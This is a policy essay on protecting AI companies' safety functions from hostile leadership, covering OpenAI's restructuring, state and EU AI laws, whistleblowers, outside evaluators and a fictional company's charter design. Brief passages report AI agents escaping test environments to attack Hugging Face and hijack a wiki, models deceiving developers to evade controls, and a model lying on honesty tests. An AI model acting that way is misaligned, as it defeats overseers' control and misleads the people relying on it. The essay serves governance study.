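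The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The campaign Not For Private Gain pointed to a financial conflict. The nonprofit, which is the safety committee's parent, will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it may have a reason to prefer speed. The campaign also regretted that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying. It still judged the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general.

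### Why Musk's lawsuit failed

A private person can sometimes sue when officials don't. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and had enriched themselves. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the for-profit business dismantled, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

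The law gave Musk three years to sue OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported, and on 18 May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had waited too long. The jury did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Its role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

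After a three-week trial, no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. The jury also did not decide whether Musk had any trust to enforce. OpenAI argued that he did not, because his money came without conditions.

Time limits on lawsuits are a serious problem for anyone protecting a safety function, because these functions often weaken gradually. An outsider who sues after the first small change can show little harm, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust, which is another reason to prefer an official as the enforcer.

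Musk was also an awkward defender of the public interest because he had founded a competitor, xAI, before he sued. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance. That seems right, although competitors may be among the few private parties who can afford a case this large.

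A donor could avoid most of these problems with a written agreement that states the conditions of the gift, names who may sue, and requires the company to certify every year that it still meets the conditions. A false certificate would be a new breach, probably with its own deadline for suing.

### The shareholding needed to sue

Delaware lets shareholders sue if a public benefit corporation's directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose, provided the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

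Listing a company's shares greatly reduces the stake plaintiffs need to sue. OpenAI's restructuring valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. While OpenAI remained unlisted, plaintiffs would have needed shares worth about $10 billion. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, would be enough.

Few such suits are likely to succeed. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest, and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. Shareholders also have little reason to sue for more caution, since delaying a model costs them money. People whom a dangerous model might hurt cannot bring this claim unless they own enough shares.

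### What developers must publish, report and keep

Laws can give outsiders information without anyone having to sue for it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

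| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework similar to California's | A summary of training data |
| Report | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents "without undue delay" |
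| Keep | Unredacted versions of published documents for five years | Unredacted versions for at least five years | Technical documents, ready for regulators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU requires developers to publish less than California does but to disclose more to regulators. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against theft. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to give the Commission a safety report on each such model, to report incidents within two to fifteen days depending on the harm, and to keep records for ten years.

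California's Act applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must follow the framework they publish, and the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months by default. That duty is valuable because OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 happened inside its own research systems.

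None of these laws requires a company to have a safety team. A hostile chief executive in California could weaken the framework, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and comply with the weaker version. But somebody would still have to assess the risks and write the summaries, and a chief executive who quietly abandoned the framework would break the law.

California's definition of an incident also leaves gaps. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside all of them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known for months that its agents had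 hijacked a German wiki site, and said nothing until independent researchers revealed it. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if no one is hurt.

Penalties differ even more than definitions. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in Europe but only $1 million for a single violation in California. Only California's attorney general can seek that penalty, so the state's law depends on the same elected official as the OpenAI agreement.

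Europe's larger penalties are still untested. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. TNW reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing. If they are right, much of what happens before a model goes on sale will fall outside the Act.

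### Attempts to override state law

A hostile federal government could remove the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so the task force needs to persuade judges.

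The administration has also promoted a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were beginning to adopt in October 2026 (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). That month, Politico published a confidential bill, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to TNW. None of the federal proposals to override state AI laws had passed by early December.

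A single national rule helps companies that operate in every state, and a strong federal law could be worth the loss of weaker state ones. A federal override of state laws without an equivalent replacement would mainly remove outsiders' access to information. OpenAI's agreements would probably survive because they rest on the supervision of charities, not on AI legislation. A founder can get similar protection by writing the main reporting duties into a contract with someone outside the company, so that those duties continue even if the statute is repealed.

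### Protection for employees who report danger

A company decides what goes into its reports, so outsiders also need to hear from its staff. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company's monitoring of its newest models during tests was inadequate. The executives answered that OpenAI needed to test quickly to keep to its release schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who relied on The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's August reply to Casar had not mentioned the warnings. Outsiders who can only ask the company questions cannot tell when it leaves out something like this.

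SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

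That protection generally depends on whom the employee tells. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said California law covers disclosures to government or within the company but not to private groups or the press. He doubted that it should cover those disclosures, Nolan reported. One reasonable argument for his view is that a private group may have no duty to keep a secret and no power to act on it. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered the AI Act since August 2026, go somewhat further by also protecting people who go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent.

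Contracts can undermine these rights. According to a letter from Warren and Trahan, OpenAI used to include clauses under which departing employees would lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice in 2024 after reporters revealed it. A founder could use the charter to ban such clauses.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

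Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator the company brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. According to Constantin, the three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

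OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another outside safety group. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate worry, because such details can help an attacker. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what its staff shared, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

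Contact with outsiders did not save the researchers' jobs, though it brought them publicity and support from Congress, where the 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. SB 53 might have protected the researchers if they had sent the same information to the attorney general and it met the Act's conditions, but neither METR nor Redwood is on the Act's list of recipients.

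The three researchers feared that OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. This is plausible even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because other employees cannot see the evidence and will probably avoid anything that looks similar.

A company that invites in an evaluator should therefore set the rules for contact before the work begins. The contract could name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, give them a recorded channel, and list what they must not share. An independent arbitrator, rather than management, would decide whether anyone had broken the rules, and an accused employee would keep their job until the ruling. With such a contract, OpenAI would have had a record of what was said, and Korbak would have known what he was allowed to say.

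### What an outside evaluator can establish

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, shows what an evaluator can find when a company cooperates. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

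A conclusion that depends on the models' limited abilities will stop holding as they improve. A later chief executive would be wrong to cite METR's agreement as evidence that the safeguards work. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A reviewer can test whether the company's evidence supports its claim, but cannot rule out a danger that the available tests might miss.

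Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version alone would have been too reassured, which is a strong argument for giving at least one outsider the unredacted report.

METR, however, depends on companies to invite it in. Nolan reported that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days to examine the Hugging Face attack, and that critics complained about the lack of time and access. Anthropic said in September that it would let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. A hostile future leader at either company could decline to invite outside evaluators back. An evaluator that hopes to return also has a reason to soften its criticism, although METR's review of Anthropic shows little sign of that.

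A founder can make the invitation harder to withdraw. The company could sign a multi-year contract with an evaluator, pay the fees in advance, and guarantee access to unredacted reports and to any model in internal use. The evaluator would have the right to publish its conclusions after a short check for security secrets. If the company ended the contract early, it would have to tell the attorney general and the public within a few days, and the evaluator would be free to say what it had been working on. These terms would give an official who can go to court an early reason to investigate, though they would not let the evaluator stop a release.

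## Testing a design before the leadership changes

A founder can test a safety function on paper while the company's leaders still support it. Someone who did not write the rules plays the hostile successor and tries to disable the function without breaking any of those rules. This section uses Tern, an invented AI company, as its example.

### Tern's release review office

Tern is a Delaware corporation with outside investors. Its founder has set up an office of 40 people to examine every new model before release, with these protections:

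- The charter requires Tern to maintain a release review office. Changing that clause takes the board and holders of 80% of the votes.
- The board appoints the head for five years. The chief executive can dismiss the head only if a majority of the independent directors agree.
- The board sets the office's money and computing power each year.
- The office can hold a release for 30 days. After that, the chief executive may release the model over its objections.
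- Every six months the office reports to an outside evaluator, which may publish the report after a check for security secrets and can sue if no report arrives.

The head reports to the board, as a company's internal auditors normally do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that internal auditors are also meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Tern's founder copied the reporting line but not the access, so the office has to ask for records.

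Even so, Tern's office has better protection than most AI companies describe in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers and gave seven of them a zero on internal audit involvement.

### The first run

The person playing the successor tries each of the eight moves from the opening section and records what stands in the way.

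| Move | Whose consent | How long | Who notices | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the mandate | The board and 80% of the votes | Months | Shareholders | Shareholders, if Tern skips the vote |
| Dismiss the head | Most independent directors | Days | Directors and staff | The head, if Tern skips the vote |
| Leave the post empty | Nobody | The day the term ends | Staff | Nobody |
| Cut money or computing power | The board | Up to a year | The office | Nobody |
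| Reorganise | Nobody, if an office keeps the name | Days | Staff | Nobody |
| Withhold information | Nobody | The same day | The office | Nobody |
| Appoint a compliant head | The board | Weeks after the term ends | The evaluator, perhaps | Nobody |
| Ignore the findings | Nobody | 30 days | The evaluator, within six months | Nobody |

The charter clause is the hardest protection to remove, so a sensible successor would leave it alone. Four of the moves need nobody's consent. An independent head could at least report three of them (reorganising, withholding records and ignoring findings) to the evaluator. The design is weakest against the fourth, leaving the post empty, because that removes the person who would report it.

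Suppose a hostile chief executive arrives in January and the term of the head of the release review office ends in March. The chief executive makes the vice president of product acting head and proposes no permanent candidate. The acting head never uses the 30-day hold, never complains about missing records, and sends the evaluator a two-page report on time in June. By then Tern has released three models without a serious review. Because the office still exists, Tern has complied with its charter, and nobody has grounds to sue.

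### The repair and the second run

The founder can fix the weakness in this row by adding three rules to the charter, protected by the 80% vote requirement. The head names in advance a deputy who takes over automatically and has the same protection against dismissal. Nobody who works on Tern's products may run the office, even temporarily. If the board has not appointed a permanent head within 120 days, Tern may not release a new model until the board does so. A contract lets the evaluator enforce these rules through arbitration.

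| Leaving the post empty | First design | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent | Nobody | Nobody for 120 days, then 80% of the votes to keep releasing models |
| How long | The day the term ends | At least 120 days, under an independent deputy |
| Who notices | Staff | Staff, the evaluator and customers waiting for a model |
| Who can sue | Nobody | The evaluator, through arbitration |

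The drawback of this repair is that an honest board would have to stop releasing models or appoint a poor candidate if it could not find a good one in four months.

On the second run, the successor tries to exploit the rules' definitions. Tern could give a new model to a million "preview" users and claim it had not released anything. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, illustrate this kind of evasion with an imaginary law that bans bicycles from a park and that only a two-thirds vote can repeal. Later legislators could reclassify newer bicycles as some other vehicle, order the park police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule think courts can usually recognise such tricks, as they do in tax cases. No court reviews Tern's releases, so its rules need to be tighter.

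AI companies have already relied on definitions in this way. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. Tern's charter should define a release by how many people outside the company can use the model, and let the head of the office decide doubtful cases.

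The bicycle law also shows why a lock has to protect itself from repeal. If the two-thirds rule protects only the ban, a bare majority can repeal the rule one day and the ban the next. Delaware law prevents this for voting thresholds in a charter, but not for policies that Tern's board adopts, including the office's budget.

After these repairs, the easiest remaining move is to appoint a compliant head, which needs only the board's consent.

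### When one event opens two locks

The board also sets Tern's budget for the office, and some of its members decide whether to dismiss the head. A successor whose allies fill the board can therefore make all three moves. They all depend on the same people, even though the table lists them on separate rows.

Suppose a single lock protects the office, the lock has a 20% chance of opening in any year, and leaders abolish the office the first time they can. The office then has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of lasting ten years.

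If a second lock is just as weak but opens independently of the first, the chance that both are open in a given year is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the office survives until both are open in the same year, it has a 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, chance of lasting ten years.

But suppose half of each lock's yearly risk comes from one event that opens both, such as a takeover of the board. That event has a 10% chance each year. In years without it, each lock has about an 11% chance of opening independently, which keeps its total yearly risk at 20%. The chance that both open in a given year is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11%, and the office's chance of lasting ten years falls to 31%.

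These figures assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's result does not affect the next. They also assume that if only one lock is opened, someone restores it before the next year begins. This last assumption may be optimistic, because a hostile chief executive who has opened one lock can often keep it open while working on the other.

| Chance of lasting ten years | Opened lock restored each year | Opened lock never restored |
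|---|---|---|
| One lock | 11% | 11% |
| Two independent locks | 66% | 20% |
| Two locks, half the risk shared | 31% | 18% |
| Two locks, all the risk shared | 11% | 11% |

Two independent locks give little more protection than one if nobody restores them after they are opened. A founder should therefore decide who has to restore a lock and by when. The 120-day limit on acting heads does this for one of Tern's locks.

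Adding more locks helps surprisingly little while the shared event remains. A third lock of the same kind, with repairs each year, would raise the office's chance from 31% to only 34%. Halving the risk of the shared event would raise it to 53%. Tern's founder would do better to give somebody outside the board a veto over the choice of head than to add another board vote. (Anthropic's special shares are useful partly because the Trust holds one and the founders another.)

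Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the others.

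Hostile leadership is a single event that can affect several safeguards together. In the first weeks of the second Trump administration, Freeman and Jacobs saw most of the tactics they had catalogued in use at almost the same time. Similarly, the employees' revolt at OpenAI in 2023 overcame all the directors' formal powers at once.

Extra protections can also do harm. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guarding nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, argues that more guards may produce less security. At Tern, the directors might approve a doubtful candidate for head because they expect the evaluator to catch any problems, while the evaluator assumes the directors have checked.

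### Warning signs, roughly in order

Freeman and Jacobs warn that by the time the legal system responds to this kind of attack, the damage may already be done. A founder therefore needs to know the early signs of erosion. The best recent evidence comes from US inspector general offices since 2025. The signs below are in approximate order, because some offices showed several at once.

1. Acting heads. In The Hill's *3 warning signs about the future of government oversight* (2025), one of the dismissed inspectors general put this first, and was especially worried about political appointees who would oversee programmes they were also running. The five Cabinet department offices that faced the steepest staff reductions had all lost their heads early in the administration and had no nominee, according to the Partnership for Public Service.
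2. Less optional work. An inspector general can choose which investigations to open, so they are easy to drop. The Treasury, Education and Housing offices had the deepest staff cuts, of 25% to 31%, and published 54% to 59% fewer investigative reports. A leader can also use up an office's time with busywork, a tactic that *Structural Deregulation* describes.
3. Late reports. The half-yearly reports for the period ending in September 2025 took an average of 106 days to become public, compared with 53 days in 2020 to 2024.
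4. Refused records. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months, sometimes citing "management preference", NOTUS reported.
5. A narrower remit. At Veterans Affairs, the new inspector general, Cheryl Mason, ended early public alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted senior staff. She also cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from a report, telling staff that they were outside its scope.
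6. Silence. Employees in several offices told NOTUS that they were afraid to raise problems. This is the hardest sign to see, because an office that finds nothing looks much like an office with nothing to find.

Most of these signs also have innocent explanations. Mason said that the alerts were burdensome and had little effect, and that she alone makes the final decisions. The late reports overlapped with a 43-day government shutdown, and delays mostly returned to normal in the next period. The Partnership for Public Service points out that a report can also be late because the watchdog took longer to write it or because the department's head held it back. The law gives the two about 120 days in total, so the average of 106 days was within the limit, though it was twice the usual figure. Publishing the date of each handover would show who caused a delay.

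*Administrative Sabotage*, a law review article, distinguishes agencies that deliberately try to kill a programme from those that neglect it or drift from its purpose. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame, but outsiders can rarely prove a motive in time. Tern's founder should instead set numerical triggers now, while nobody can claim they are aimed at a particular leader. For example, the founder could require the evaluator to alert the attorney general if any two of these happen within a year: an acting head serves for more than 120 days, a report is more than 30 days late, a fifth of the office's posts are empty, or Tern refuses two requests for records.

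### The objection to locks

Every protection against a hostile successor also makes Tern's office harder for a good one to reform. The office may be captured, with a head who clears every model to please old friends in management. It may also be wrong about which dangers matter, or become obsolete as the technology changes. A new chief executive who wanted to fix any of these problems would face the same 80% vote as a hostile one.

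Legal scholars have long debated this problem as entrenchment, which Posner and Vermeule define as making statutes or rules that bind later legislators. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport's argument that such a law would work like a constitutional restraint, which Congress cannot create by ordinary legislation. Michael Klarman objects that entrenchment conflicts with the democratic principle that "present majorities rule themselves".

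Posner and Vermeule reply that legislators bind their successors all the time. A sunset clause is the opposite of a lock, since it stops later legislators from keeping a law by doing nothing, yet hardly anyone thinks sunset clauses are illegitimate. Ordinary statutes last until someone repeals them, which is already a compromise between stability and flexibility, and Posner and Vermeule see no reason why the same compromise should suit every subject.

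That is a good answer to the claim that locks are always wrong, but it does not show that any particular lock is wise. McGinnis and Rappaport's argument does not apply to Tern, because corporate law expressly allows a charter to bind later managers. Klarman's objection is also weaker there, since investors can read the charter before they buy shares, but it still has some force because the people Tern's models affect never agreed to be protected by a bad office.

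Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, compare formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules, with functional entrenchment, which makes change harder in practice, and ask why public law condemns only the first. The comparison also applies to companies. If Tern signs ten-year contracts for computing power, its later leaders will have to sell a great deal of AI to pay for them. A founder who signs those contracts but refuses to lock in a safety office, out of respect for future leaders' freedom, has still limited that freedom in a way that favours speed.

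Whether a lock is worth having depends on who is likely to try to weaken the office, and on how much harm it would do to lose a good office or keep a bad one. Suppose that of 100 attempts to weaken offices like Tern's, hostile leaders make 75 and leaders with good reasons make 25, and that a lock stops 80% of both. It would save 60 useful offices and preserve 20 that needed to change. The lock is then worth having unless keeping a bad office does more than three times as much harm as losing a good one. If the 75 and 25 were reversed, the lock would be worth having only if losing a good office did more than three times as much harm as keeping a bad one.

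### Locking the duty and leaving the rules open

One reply to the objection is to lock only the duty to review models and report on them. The safety rules, such as danger thresholds and test methods, could still change after a delay. At Tern, the charter would protect the office, its head and its reports, while the board could change any threshold with 90 days' public notice.

Anthropic's experience supports leaving the rules open to change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's safety policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because crossing a threshold could require a very expensive slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that such an incentive could give a misleading picture of the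 risk. A threshold that nobody can change would strengthen that incentive.

But companies do weaken rules that they are free to change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for a July 2026 safety index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. In the comments on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of framework to change dramatically. Both are right, so the delay matters because it leaves the company free to change its mind but gives staff, regulators and customers time to respond.

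Anthropic has adopted only part of this arrangement. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a risk report every three to six months and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review. But the board can change the reporting duty, like the rest of the policy, and a new version can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

A hostile successor at Tern could still defeat the arrangement by waiting 90 days and then setting the thresholds so high that no model would reach them. If the office's only duty were to check whether Tern had followed its own rules, it would have to report every six months that Tern was in compliance. Gallagher similarly criticizes the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with California law, arguing that an auditor would probably find the company compliant because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

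The locked duty must therefore include a judgement that does not depend on the company's rules. For each model, the office should say whether it thinks the release is safe, what evidence it lacked, and whether any recent rule change affected the result. Even if the successor rewrote every threshold, they would still receive an opinion about the actual danger and have to pass it on. The delay should apply only to changes that loosen a rule. If an old rule turned out to be dangerous, for example because a required test exposed a model to theft, the evaluator could agree to waive the delay.

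This version answers most of the objection. The office can change its methods if it is mistaken about a danger, and if it becomes obsolete, Tern loses 40 salaries and some computing power. The design handles capture less well, because the same protections would cover a captured head who wrote reassuring opinions. The evaluator should therefore be able to examine a few models a year itself and publish any disagreement with the office, and the head's five-year term should not be renewable.

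The reply also gives up important protection if the founder locks in only reviews and reports, because a warning may arrive after the model is already in use. The charter should therefore include Tern's 30-day hold as well. The hold is short enough that one mistaken decision by the office could not ruin the company, and long enough for the evaluator, the directors and the attorney general to read the warning before the release.
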